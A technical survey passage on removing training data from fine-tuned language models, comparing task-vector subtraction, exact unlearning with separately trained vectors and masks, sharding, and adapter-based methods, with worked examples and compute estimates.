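In a first attempt with a language model, Tang and colleagues used Unmerge to remove 20 of the TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B. The pass over the data took 43 seconds, and the edited model did slightly better than RMU on TOFU's test of forgetting, with almost the same general usefulness. The comparison somewhat favours Unmerge, because they tuned it lightly with the help of a retrained model but ran RMU with default settings.

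The standard version of the method had also failed on this model. The forget and retain directions overlapped almost completely, and the model lost knowledge of both groups of authors together. To get a selective edit, the researchers had to remove 1,024 retained directions from the forget set's directions and then subtract at a strength of 64, compared with at most 2.5 in the image experiments. They acknowledge that an edit this strong does more than undo what fine-tuning added and pushes the model away from the forget set.

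### When the forget set is a handful of unrelated records

Unmerge works only when the forget set has something in common that the rest of the data lacks. In one experiment with the same tree images, Tang and colleagues used half the images of each kind of tree as the forget set. The edit lowered accuracy on both halves alike, because it acted on the general concept of an oak or a maple rather than on particular photographs. The overall score was still as high as 0.97, so it did not reveal the problem.

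In the other experiment, the forget set was a random selection of images, and Unmerge changed almost nothing. The other methods tested also failed. Those that train on random labels appeared to forget, but they made the removed images easier to identify, which would be worse than doing nothing for a person who had asked for erasure. An attacker trying to work out which images had been in the training data was right 84 to 88% of the time, compared with 63 to 68% for a retrained model.

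Many deletion requests probably fall somewhere between these experiments and the removal of a whole class. Everything a model has learned about one named person may form a group with its own directions, as the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark do to some extent, but a few scattered purchases or photographs probably won't. Unmerge computes a separability score before it edits the model, so the developer can find out early that the method can't fulfill a request. The developer then has to retrain the model, unless it was trained in separate parts from the start so that subtraction is exact.

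## Training in separate parts so that subtraction is exact

A developer who expects deletion requests can make subtraction exact by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on each person's or source's data and adding up the resulting task vectors. To delete one person's or source's data, the developer subtracts the corresponding vector. This takes more training at the start than fine-tuning one model on everyone's data, and merging hundreds of vectors can ruin the model's quality unless the developer takes steps to prevent it.

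### Why the subtraction is exact

Let $\theta_0$ be the base model and $\tau_i$ the task vector from fine-tuning it on person $i$'s data alone. The merged model, and the model after deleting person $u$, are

$$\theta_{\text{all}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \tau_i$$

$$\theta_{\text{all}} - \tau_u = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \neq u} \tau_i$$

The second line is the model the developer would have built without person $u$, because no vector depends on anyone else's data. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) uses the average instead of the sum, which works equally well if the developer stores the total and divides by the number of people left. Computers round when they add, so the last digits can differ unless the developer stores the total in a number format that adds exactly.

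Joint fine-tuning gives no such guarantee, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Take one step on person $a$'s data and then one on person $b$'s, with learning rate $\eta$ and gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\, g_a(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\, g_b(\theta_1)$$

Undoing $a$'s step leaves $\theta_0 - \eta\, g_b(\theta_1)$, but training on $b$ alone would have given $\theta_0 - \eta\, g_b(\theta_0)$. The two differ whenever $a$'s step changed $b$'s gradient.

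Suppose the model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Person $a$'s data pulls it towards 4, person $b$'s data pulls it towards 2, and each training step covers half the remaining distance. Training separately gives vectors of 2 and 1, so the merged weight is 3, and subtracting $a$'s vector leaves 1, the same as training on $b$ alone. In joint training, $a$'s step comes first and moves the weight to 2, which is already $b$'s target, so $b$'s step is zero. Subtracting $a$'s step then leaves 0 instead of 1. For this reason, Tang and colleagues define the retained part of a jointly trained vector as whatever remains after their edit, rather than assuming that the vector is the sum of a forget vector and a retain vector.

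After joint training, the developer can still delete exactly by going back to a checkpoint from before the forget set first appeared and repeating the rest of the run without it. The earlier the forget set first appeared, the less compute this saves. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) calculates that if $m$ examples lie at random positions in a run that passes over the data once, the developer has to repeat about $m/(m+1)$ of it, which is half the run for one example and 95% for twenty. In a test on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, removing a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

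### What the developer has to keep

Storing every vector takes as much space as storing a full copy of the model for each person, so Kuo and colleagues store only the sum of the vectors. When someone requests removal, they fine-tune on that person's data again to recreate the vector, and then subtract it. The developer therefore has to keep the data until then. If the data is gone and nobody stored the vector, exact subtraction is impossible.

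Retraining must also be deterministic, so that it reproduces the old vector bit for bit. If the new run gives a slightly different vector $\tau'_u$, subtracting it leaves $\tau_u - \tau'_u$ in the model. According to Kuo and colleagues, deterministic retraining requires fixed random seeds for the starting values and data order, deterministic GPU routines, and identical software and hardware.

Abdullah X showed that this is possible for models of a useful size. Repeating a fine-tuning run of Pythia 2.8B reproduced all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model and the internal state of the optimiser. The second run used the same GPU setup, reset the random seeds before every small batch, and switched off features that trade reproducibility for speed. The tests covered only single-GPU training. The software library used, PyTorch, also comes with a warning that results may differ between versions, platforms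 and devices.

A deletion request may arrive years after training, when the original GPUs are no longer in service. The developer can save a short fingerprint (a hash) of each vector and check the recomputed vector against it before subtracting. This check would prevent a faulty deletion, but after a mismatch the developer would have to retrain everyone else's vectors. Storing the vectors avoids this problem and is practical if they are small. Kuo and colleagues used LoRA adapters instead of full vectors and needed 95 GB for 2,500 Reddit users, or 38 MB each.

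Subtracting a vector can't remove what the model learned in pre-training, because every vector starts from $\theta_0$, which already contains it. If a customer's public posts were in the pre-training data, deleting the customer's vector removes only what fine-tuning added. The method therefore suits a firm that fine-tunes an existing model on its customers' records, but it can't help the company that pre-trained the model.

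### How SIFT-Masks keeps the merged model useful

Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, on each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. When they averaged the 200 task vectors, the probability that the model gave to the correct answers fell to the base model's level, about 11%, so the fine-tuning had become useless. Averaging shrinks each author's vector to a two-hundredth of its size, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

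Their remedy, SIFT-Masks (short for sign-fixed tuning masks), raised the probability to 99%. It works as follows.

1. Before any training, the developer draws a random vector $v$ that contains +1 or −1 for each weight. Everyone shares it.
2. While fine-tuning on one person's data, the developer checks the task vector after every step and sets to zero each entry whose sign disagrees with $v$. This is the clipping step.
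3. The developer records which entries are not zero in a mask $m_i$, which takes one bit per weight, then adds the vector to the total and discards it.
4. To answer person $i$, the developer applies the mask to the average of the $T$ vectors:

$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{T}\, m_i \odot \sum_j \tau_j$$

Take four weights with $v = (+,-,+,-)$, and suppose one step of fine-tuning on Ann's data would change them by $(0.3, 0.2, -0.1, -0.4)$. Clipping leaves $(0.3, 0, 0, -0.4)$, so her mask is $(1,0,0,1)$. If Ben's clipped vector is $(0.1, -0.2, 0.4, 0)$, the total is $(0.4, -0.2, 0.4, -0.4)$. Ann's version of the model uses half of the total's first and last entries. The result, $(0.2, 0, 0, -0.2)$, points in nearly the same direction as her own vector. If Ben leaves, the developer subtracts his vector and deletes his mask. Ann's mask stays the same, and her version now uses exactly her own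 vector.

The method needs both the signs and the masks. Fixing the signs stops the vectors from cancelling out and hardly lowers the accuracy of the individual models. But the total then changes many weights that Ann's training had set to zero, often because her data pulled them the other way. In a test with 100 Twitter users, fixing the signs without applying masks brought the merged model closer to the individual ones but barely improved its accuracy. Masks without shared signs didn't work well either. Localize-and-Stitch, an earlier method, keeps only the most important entries of each vector, so it too can make a mask from one person's data. Kuo and colleagues applied such masks to the merged model and got an answer probability of 24% on TOFU, compared with 94% for SIFT-Masks in the same test.

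They also ran the method on datasets of 500 users each from Twitter, Reddit and Stack Overflow. The figures below, from their broadest comparison, are answer probability for TOFU and accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset and model | SIFT-Masks | TALL-masks | Plain merging | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, GPT2-XL | 95.7% | 50.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| TOFU, Llama 3.2 1B | 82.4% | 41.2% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
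| TOFU, FLAN-T5-Large | 47.5% | 18.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Twitter sentiment, Llama 3.2 1B | 83.8% | 82.5% | 78.3% | 73.4% |
| Reddit topics, FLAN-T5-Large | 78.7% | 74.8% | 61.1% | 46.2% |
| Stack Overflow topics, FLAN-T5-Large | 71.2% | 69.7% | 64.8% | 48.8% |

The 99% is therefore close to a best case. GPT2-XL scored between 94% and 97% in other runs, and FLAN-T5-Large didn't reach 50%. The advantage over plain merging is much smaller on the three datasets of real users, where the base model could already do the task fairly well. TALL-masks, an older masking method, occasionally did better, for example with Llama on Reddit (60.3% against 51.8%).

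These scores also depend on applying the right person's mask to each question, which is easy when users log in but harder when anyone can ask about anything. Kuo and colleagues tested the harder case on MUSE's news articles, using word overlap to guess which article a question was about. SIFT-Masks scored 48.6 on questions about the retained articles, compared with 33.1 for plain merging and 55.0 for a model retrained without the forget set. Someone with no mask, such as a new user or one whose data the developer has deleted, gets the plain merged model, so the method works better for a personalised service than for a general assistant.

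### Why other masks make deletion expensive

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, designed TALL-masks to save space, not to delete data. With it, they compressed 20 fine-tuned image models from 57 GB to 8.2 GB and kept 99.7% of the performance. A mask keeps a weight if the task's own change is large compared with everyone else's combined:

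$$m_i = \mathbf{1}\{|\tau_i| \ge \lambda_i\, |\tau_{\text{total}} - \tau_i|\}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is a threshold that the developer tunes. Because the formula includes the total, one person's departure can change everyone's mask. Suppose three people change a weight by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, and the threshold is 1. The first person's mask drops the weight, since 0.3 is less than the others' combined 0.4. If the third person leaves, the others' share falls to 0.1 and the first person's mask should keep the weight. To update the masks, the developer needs the vector of each person who stays. Those vectors are no longer stored, so the developer has to retrain them.

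*EMR-Merging* (2024) has the same difficulty. For each weight, the method picks the sign with the larger total, then takes the largest change with that sign. It then compares each person's vector with the combined one to compute that person's mask and rescaling factor. If the person with the largest change leaves, the developer needs the next largest, which subtraction can't recover.

Any step that uses everyone's data or vectors together causes this problem. TIES-merging has it even without masks because it computes signs from all the vectors, and APA has it because it groups similar data before training. SIFT-Masks avoids it because its sign vector is random and each mask depends on only one person's data.

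Kuo and colleagues compare the methods by storage and by how many people's data the developer must retrain on, in the worst case, after one deletion. $T$ is the number of people, $S$ is the number of groups (shards) in methods that use them, and one unit of storage is a full copy of the model. The last two columns give the values for 500 people and 20 shards.

| Method | Retrained per deletion | Storage | Retrained, 500 people | Storage, 500 people |
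|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fine-tuning | $T$ | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| SISA | $T/S$ | $S$ | 25 | 20 |
| APA | $T$ | $S$ | 500 | 20 |
| Plain merging | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, merging only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TIES-merging | $T$ | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| TALL-masks, *EMR-Merging* | $T$ | $1 + T/32$ | 500 | 16.6 |
| SIFT-Masks | 1 | $1 + T/32$ | 1 | 16.6 |

Each mask takes 1/32 of the storage of a model copy because it uses one bit per parameter where the model uses 32. TALL-masks can need even more training steps than joint fine-tuning. To delete one person's data out of 500, the developer has to retrain the other 499 vectors for 20 steps each, or 9,980 steps in total, while joint retraining took at most 800.

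### Testing the 250-fold saving

Kuo and colleagues report that their method uses up to 250 times less compute for exact unlearning. The figure compares how many people's data each approach must retrain on as all 500 people leave one by one. Joint fine-tuning retrains on 499 people's data after the first deletion, 498 after the second, and so on, for a total of nearly 125,000. Separate training retrains on each person's data only once more, or about 500 in all. The count assumes that a model must train on each person's data to serve that person well, which they acknowledge holds only in some settings, such as TOFU.

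Training steps give a smaller ratio. Joint fine-tuning took up to 800 steps for everyone together, whereas separate training took 20 steps per person. A deletion therefore takes 20 steps instead of at most 800, a 40-fold saving. But preparing 500 separate vectors takes 10,000 steps, against 800 for the joint model. After $k$ deletions the totals are

$$10{,}000 + 20k \quad \text{and} \quad 800 + 800k$$

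The two totals are equal at $k \approx 11.8$, so separate training takes fewer steps from the twelfth deletion onwards. If all 500 people leave, it takes 20,000 steps instead of 400,800, a 20-fold saving.

Counting steps compares compute fairly only if each step processes the same number of examples. On the three datasets of real users, a batch held 128 examples, or all of a person's data if there was less. Every Stack Overflow user had at least 124 examples, so the batches were almost equal and break-even does come at the twelfth deletion. Twitter users had only 81 on average, so the separate steps take less compute and break-even comes earlier, at the seventh or eighth deletion. On TOFU, every batch held 20 examples and there were only 200 authors to prepare, so separate training uses less compute overall from the fifth deletion.

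The number of deletions needed to break even hardly depends on how many people there are, assuming that joint training needs the same number of passes on a larger dataset. If separate training makes $p$ passes over each person's data and joint training makes $q$ passes over all of it, break-even comes after about $p/q - 1$ deletions. On Stack Overflow, separate training took about 13 passes and joint training took one. On TOFU, they took 20 and four.

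The number of training steps affects the break-even point more. If 200 joint steps were enough, break-even among 500 people would move to the 55th deletion. A test on 100 Reddit users gave similar accuracy with only 10 separate steps each, and training with that few would move break-even to the sixth deletion.

These sums also hold only if the developer retrains the joint model after every request. A developer who handles requests in batches needs only one joint run per batch. Forty deletions at 20 steps each take 800 steps, so with 40 or more requests in a batch, separate training saves no compute at removal and never makes up for the compute spent on preparation.

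A developer may also never receive a deletion request. Bourtoule and colleagues used Google's figures on right-to-be-forgotten requests to estimate a realistic rate of about one request per million records. At that rate, the Stack Overflow dataset of 97,000 examples would probably receive none. A service that handles medical or financial records could receive many more, so a developer should estimate the number before choosing this method.

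### Retraining one part instead of subtracting it

The developer can also keep the separately trained parts unmerged and replace the affected one. This doesn't require deterministic training, because the developer throws the old part away and trains a new one on its remaining data. This doesn't work with a merged model, because the old part is already combined with the others.

SISA, proposed by Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the data into shards and trains a complete model on each. Every query runs through all the models, and their answers are combined by vote. Within a shard, training adds the data one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each new slice, so the developer can restart from the last checkpoint before the deleted record was added. With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. On average, the checkpoints reduce the retraining for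 a single request by a factor of at most 1.5.

The advantage fades when the developer handles requests in batches. With $S$ shards and $K$ requests spread at random, the share of the data to retrain is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

For 20 shards, this is 34% for eight requests and 95% for sixty. Bourtoule and colleagues accordingly found that sharding stops saving time once a batch has more than three times as many requests as there are shards. They tested 20 shards with 50 slices each:

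| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (top five guesses) |

Accuracy drops on ImageNet because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the examples of each class. Starting from a model pre-trained on public data solves much of this problem. With a pre-trained model and ten shards, top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about four percentage points and top-5 accuracy by less than one.

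Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, object that retraining even one shard can interrupt a live service. In S³T, their method, each slice of data trains the LoRA adapter in a different layer, starting from the top layer, so the $i$-th adapter depends only on slices 1 to $i$. To delete a record from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones, without retraining. Quality falls with each deletion, and a deletion from slice 1 disables every adapter. The developer therefore trains several copies in advance with the slices in different orders, and serves whichever copy has the most working adapters left. With $L$ slices, $L$ well-chosen orders are enough for the best deletion performance. As with SIFT-Masks, the developer does the extra training before knowing whether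 anyone will ask for a deletion.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the compute needed for preparation low by using larger parts. The researchers trained one LoRA adapter on each of 21 websites, with roughly 10,000 to 86,000 pages per site. To remove a page, the developer retrains only that site's adapter, which they found up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole dataset. The total training time was about the same however finely they divided the data, so even the first deletion can save compute. Smaller groups reduce the compute needed for each deletion and gave better predictions, but leave the developer with more adapters to manage.

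Fleshman and colleagues tested deletion by giving the model the first half of a page and measuring its perplexity on the second half. After the adapter was retrained without the deleted pages, perplexity on those pages rose from 1.8 to 11.9 with Llama-2-7B and from 1.4 to 15.4 with Mistral-7B. The original adapters had clearly memorised pages that the retrained ones had not. Some of these public web pages may also have been in the base models' pre-training data, and retraining an adapter can't remove their influence there. AdapterSwap also has to find the right adapter for each query, which it did 69 to 81% of the time.

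## Removing data with adapters: training, merging, stacking and routing

Only developers who trained the model in separate parts before any removal request can use exact subtraction. Others can freeze the finished model and train an adapter that suppresses the forget set, which may take only minutes on a single GPU. How well this works depends on the adapter's training objective and on whether the adapter runs for every query or only some.

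### Choosing what the adapter should learn

The developer chooses which matrices get an adapter, sets the rank and freezes everything except the adapters. The training loss needs one term that moves the model away from the forget set and, in most methods, another that preserves its behavior on the retain set.

Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model with the adapter gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y|x)$ for the original model's. Gradient ascent makes the true answers less likely by minimising

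$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

This quantity has no lower limit, so training never stops pushing. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push fade:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, where $\rho = \pi/\pi_0$. At the start, both $\rho$ and the multiplier are 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier falls to 0.18 when the answer is 100 times less likely than before training, and to 0.02 when it is 10,000 times less likely.

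The developer can also use the ordinary loss to train on substitute answers, such as refusals, random answers or false statements. The loss then levels off by itself, as it does in the fine-tuning that produces a task vector. But this also teaches the model a new behavior, and a model trained to refuse can start refusing questions that it should answer.

To limit unwanted changes to the model, the developer can keep training it on correct answers from the retain set, or penalise changes in its whole distribution of answers on that set. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$. Computing it normally requires a second copy of the original model in memory. Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, point out that an adapter makes this copy unnecessary, because switching the adapter off restores the original model.

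They tested this on a version of OLMo-7B, an open language model, that competition organisers had fine-tuned to memorise invented stories, fake biographies and some real documents. They trained rank-5 adapters with NPO and various retain terms, five times for each setting. In the table of averages below, the answer score combines how badly the model answers on the forget set and how well on the retain set. The attack score is 1 if an attacker trying to identify the training data does no better than chance. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

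| Retain term | Passes over the data | Answer score | Attack score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.510 |
| Correct answers | 10 | 0.431 | 0.657 | 0.461 |
| Correct answers | 20 | 0.449 | 0.389 | 0.449 |
| KL penalty | 10 | 0.369 | 0.699 | 0.441 |
| KL penalty | 20 | 0.332 | 0.400 | 0.370 |
| Both | 10 | 0.349 | 0.165 | 0.465 |
| Both | 20 | 0.453 | 0.620 | 0.449 |

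With only one of the two terms, the attack score was well past its best after 20 passes, whereas with both it was still rising. So the developer has to stop training at the right moment, which is hard to predict. With correct answers alone, the attack score after ten passes had a standard deviation of 0.269 across runs that differed only in random seed. Even with the weights frozen, scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by at least 4.5 points in every setting, because every answer passes through the adapter.

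### Reversing an adapter that has learned the data

A developer can instead train the adapter to learn the forget set and then subtract it from the model, like a compact task vector. Adding this adapter, or subtracting one trained to suppress the data, would strengthen the memory that the developer wants to remove.

To subtract an adapter, a developer negates only one of its two thin matrices. Flipping the sign of every number in the adapter file changes nothing, because $(-B)(-A) = BA$. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore negates $B$ and leaves $A$ unchanged. Similarly, multiplying both matrices by $\lambda$ multiplies the edit by $\lambda^2$, so halving both gives a quarter of the edit instead of half.

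Reversal also requires an adapter trained only on the forget set. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) taught facts to Llama 3.2-3B through an adapter and then tried several ways of removing half of them. Negating the whole adapter removed 99.8% of the facts in the forget set but left only 0.4% of those in the retain set, apparently because the adapter held both. They count any output without the right answer as forgotten, so a model that has lost everything scores close to 100%.

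Their own method works on parts of the adapter. It starts with gradient ascent, leaving out the component of each step that would harm performance on the retain set. It then deletes or subtracts the rank dimensions that respond most to the forget set, and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. This removed 77.4% of the facts in the forget set and kept 71.6% of the others. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone removed as many but kept only 35.2%. On another model, Gemma 3-4B, the full method removed 64.0% and kept 61.8%, so it lost more than a third of the facts it should have kept.

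### Adding adapters without cross terms

Adding two adapters is another place where the algebra goes wrong. The combined edit should be $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, but adding the matrices separately gives

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms connect the inputs that one adapter reads to the outputs that the other one writes, which nobody trained the model to do. They can be as large as the edits themselves. Take the rank-1 adapter from the earlier example, with $B_1 = (2, 1)^\top$ and $A_1 = (0.1, 0.2)$, and add one with $B_2 = (0, 1)^\top$ and $A_2 = (0.3, 0)$. The correct sum and the result of adding the matrices separately are

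$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Zhang and colleagues define addition in this second way, matrix by matrix, and start all their adapters from the same $A$ in the hope that they will combine better. This could help because adding only the $B$ matrices is correct if two adapters have exactly the same $A$, since $B_1A + B_2A = (B_1 + B_2)A$. Ordinary training makes the two $A$ matrices diverge, but Yang and colleagues describe a variant, LoRA-FA, that freezes $A$ at its random starting values and can still match normal performance. For adapters that already exist, the developer can multiply out each $BA$ before adding, or place the $B$ matrices side by side and stack the $A$ matrices vertically. Both methods are exact, but the second produces an adapter whose rank is the sum of the two adapters'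 ranks.

### LUNE: training on false answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LUNE*, train the adapter on false answers and use no retain set. To remove the fact that the capital of France is Paris, for example, they train the model to answer "Lyon". A language model writes the false answers, and a filter removes any that hedge or repeat the truth. They tested the method on 7-billion-parameter models with four benchmarks. In each cell below, the left figure is the share of questions on which the model no longer gives the true answer, and the right figure is its score on a general test as a percentage of the original model's.

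| Benchmark | LUNE | Fine-tuning all weights | Subtracting a task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-RELAT (invented family relations) | 91.2 / 95.1 | 88.7 / 90.2 | 81.0 / 91.8 |
| RWKU (real-world facts) | 88.5 / 93.7 | 85.1 / 89.4 | 76.8 / 89.2 |
| KnowUnDo (private facts) | 91.8 / 95.6 | 89.0 / 91.5 | 82.7 / 92.4 |
| TOFU (invented authors) | 89.0 / 94.4 | 86.4 / 89.9 | 78.3 / 90.8 |

The adapter beat both alternatives on every benchmark, which is direct evidence for preferring a suppressing adapter to plain subtraction. It was less reliable against questions reworded to get at the removed facts, which recovered the true answer in 16 to 21% of cases.

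The reported privacy gain is harder to interpret. An attacker trying to tell whether the model had trained on a given example was right 17 to 19% of the time, and Liu and colleagues treat a lower rate as better. But if half of the examples came from the training data, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and an attacker who is right 18% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 82% of the time. Bronec and Helcl's attack score avoids this problem by penalising results both above and below chance.

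The quality of the false answers matters a lot. On RWKU, flat contradictions removed 88.5% of the facts, hedged statements ("Paris may not always be considered France's capital") 78.0%, and irrelevant ones 65.3%. The adapter's rank matters less, since performance stopped improving at about 16. In one of the researchers' examples, the model learns to say that a Microsoft employee works at Google. Someone who asked a company to erase her data may object to its model making false statements about her, so a refusal is safer in such cases.

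### EUL and O3: one module for several requests

Chen and Yang's unlearning layers from 2023, which later papers call EUL, were an early answer to the problem of repeated requests. They trained each layer to move the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keep them close on the retain set. To fuse the layers, they looked for a single matrix that reproduces each layer's output on its own forget set as closely as possible. If layer $i$ has matrix $U_i$, and $G_i$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the inputs from its forget set, least squares gives

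$$U = \left(\sum_i U_i G_i\right)\left(\sum_i G_i\right)^{-1}$$

With a single weight per layer, the formula is a weighted average. If two layers have weights 2 and 0, and their forget sets contribute $G_1 = 3$ and $G_2 = 1$, the fused weight is 1.5. A large forget set therefore pulls the fused weight towards that of its own layer, which may make the removal of a small set less effective. The formula also ignores retained inputs, so the fusion itself does not protect them.

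Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, compared EUL with their own system, O3, on Llama-2-7B. O3 trains one LoRA adapter for all requests, using refusals or random answers and no retain set. When a new request arrives, training continues from the existing adapter, with a penalty for reusing the directions in which it already changes the layer's output. In the notation used here, the penalty is

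$$L_{\text{orth}} = \|B_{t-1}^\top B_t\|^2$$

where $B_{t-1}$ is the matrix after the previous request and $B_t$ is the one in training. The penalty is zero when the two sets of directions are at right angles. It has a weight of only 0.1 in the total loss, and it takes account of earlier requests only through the latest version of the adapter.

For each request, O3 also trains a detector, a smaller language model with its own adapter, on the text of the forget set. For a new question, the detector checks at every layer how far the question lies from the forget set as a whole and how close it comes to any single example. The system turns the result into a weight $w$ and takes the largest weight that any detector gives. A layer then computes

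$$h = Wx + w(x)\,BAx$$

A question that closely resembles a forget set gets nearly the full adapter, while others should get little of it. (The published formula for $w$ never goes below 0.5, since it applies a sigmoid function to a number between 0 and 10, so anyone building the system should check the released code.)

After three successive unlearning requests on TOFU, O3 reduced accuracy on the forget set from 85.3% to 15.5%, while accuracy on retained authors fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. EUL left accuracy on the forget set at 80.1%. On CLINC150, where the model sorts users' requests by topic, EUL forgot more, cutting accuracy on the forget set from 99.9% to zero, while O3 left it at 40.6%. But EUL lowered the score on an unrelated test of reasoning about sentences from 88.7% to 76.3%, and O3 didn't lower it. Gao and colleagues list the whole model as trainable for every competing method,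 so their version of EUL may not have used small added layers.

O3's forgetting may also be less reliable than these figures suggest. In *Rotation Control Unlearning*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran O3 on the same three TOFU requests and got 30.9% accuracy on the forget set, twice the original figure, with about the same retained accuracy. Their variant reached 20.6% on the forget set. It uses the same rank as O3 but has 8.39 million trainable parameters instead of 19.99 million, because it adapts only the attention matrices in each layer.

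### LUMoE: a separate adapter for each request

*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes LUMoE, a system for models that take both images and text. The developer trains a separate adapter for each removal request, which teaches the model to refuse questions about the people, films, animals or companies in the forget set. To route a query, the system uses GLM-4V-Plus, a commercial model from another company, to identify the subject of the question or picture. It then looks up the name in its lists of removed subjects and merges the matching adapter into the model for that query. If there is no match, or the routing is uncertain, the original model answers.

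Li and colleagues tested LUMoE on LLaVA-7B with four requests drawn from 127 well-known subjects. Scores for the quality of refusals on the forget sets ranged from 0.95 to 1.00, and scores for correct answers on the retain sets from 0.88 to 0.94. Neither set of scores changed as more requests arrived. When they instead trained the refusals into the model one request after another, without a router, the model refused more and more often, even on questions about retained subjects, and the retain scores ended between 0.19 and 0.27.

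The forgetting scores favour LUMoE because the judge credits only refusals, not wrong answers. Gradient ascent doesn't teach a model to refuse, so it scored 0.38 at best on this model. A model retrained without the forget set might score badly too, since it could well guess instead of refusing.

The method depends almost entirely on the router. When Li and colleagues replaced it with each of two smaller open models, the new routers still identified subjects correctly 97 to 98% of the time on average. But on one of the four requests, the score for retained questions fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with one router and 0.73 with the other. The router also needs knowledge of the subject that the main model is supposed to have unlearned. A commercial model can recognise a famous actor in a photograph, but a router probably can't identify a private person whose picture comes without a name.

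### What an adapter saves, and compared with what

The compute saved by using adapters depends heavily on whether the baseline is fine-tuning all the weights or retraining from scratch, and claims of savings may use either.

An adapter mostly saves memory compared with full fine-tuning. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, stores a gradient and two running averages for every trainable weight, in addition to the weight itself. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, the model Gao and colleagues used, therefore keeps about 27 billion numbers in memory (four times 6,758 million). O3 has only 20 million trainable parameters, so it keeps about 6.8 billion, a quarter as many. Both methods also store the intermediate results of each layer. Yagnik and colleagues used adapters on models of 3 and 4 billion parameters that fit on a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory.

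The saving in time is smaller because the data still has to pass through the whole frozen model, and gradients still have to pass back through it to reach the adapters. Training skips only computing the gradients of the frozen weights, which is about a third of the work. A KL penalty can cancel that saving, because each retained example needs another forward pass with the adapter off.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that LUNE reduces computing by about an order of magnitude. They base this on formulas rather than measured hours, and they compare training an adapter on the false answers with fine-tuning all the weights on the full dataset. Most of the claimed time saving therefore comes from using less data, and fine-tuning all the weights on the same false answers would save nearly as much.

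Full fine-tuning and adapter training both take so little compute relative to retraining a large language model that the choice between them hardly affects the saving. For the million-token request in the earlier example, full fine-tuning for ten passes over the forget set and an equal amount of retained text takes about 0.0002% of the compute of pre-training, and training an adapter on the same text takes about 0.00013%. LUMoE's adapters each took about 11 minutes to train on A100 GPUs.

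On a benchmark, removing data with an adapter can take more compute than retraining. Models learn TOFU's authors in a short fine-tuning run, so retraining means repeating only that run. Kuo and colleagues retrained with four passes over the 4,000 questions, or 16,000 example passes. LUNE's settings for TOFU list 4,000 samples and 50 passes. If those are all training examples and training doesn't stop early, the total is 200,000 example passes. Even if each took a third less work, removing the authors would take about eight times as much compute as training a clean model. A good result on TOFU is therefore no evidence of a saving in compute, though this doesn't make LUNE a poor choice for removing knowledge learned in pre-training.

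### Choosing how to deploy the adapter

A developer who shares the weights should merge the adapter into them, because a recipient could detach a separate adapter. Merging also suits a single removal that the developer doesn't expect to undo, since it adds no computation to each query. But the edit then affects every query, so the developer should measure the loss of general ability before releasing the merged model.

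Merging several adapters is riskier. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) warns that adapters trained without constraints overlap heavily and that adding them all to the weights damages performance on retained data. Overlap can also help removal. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026), adapters were trained separately for different requests, but each also partly suppressed what the others were meant to remove. Leaving one adapter out of the merge therefore didn't fully restore what it had targeted, which is a problem for a developer who later has to reverse that removal.

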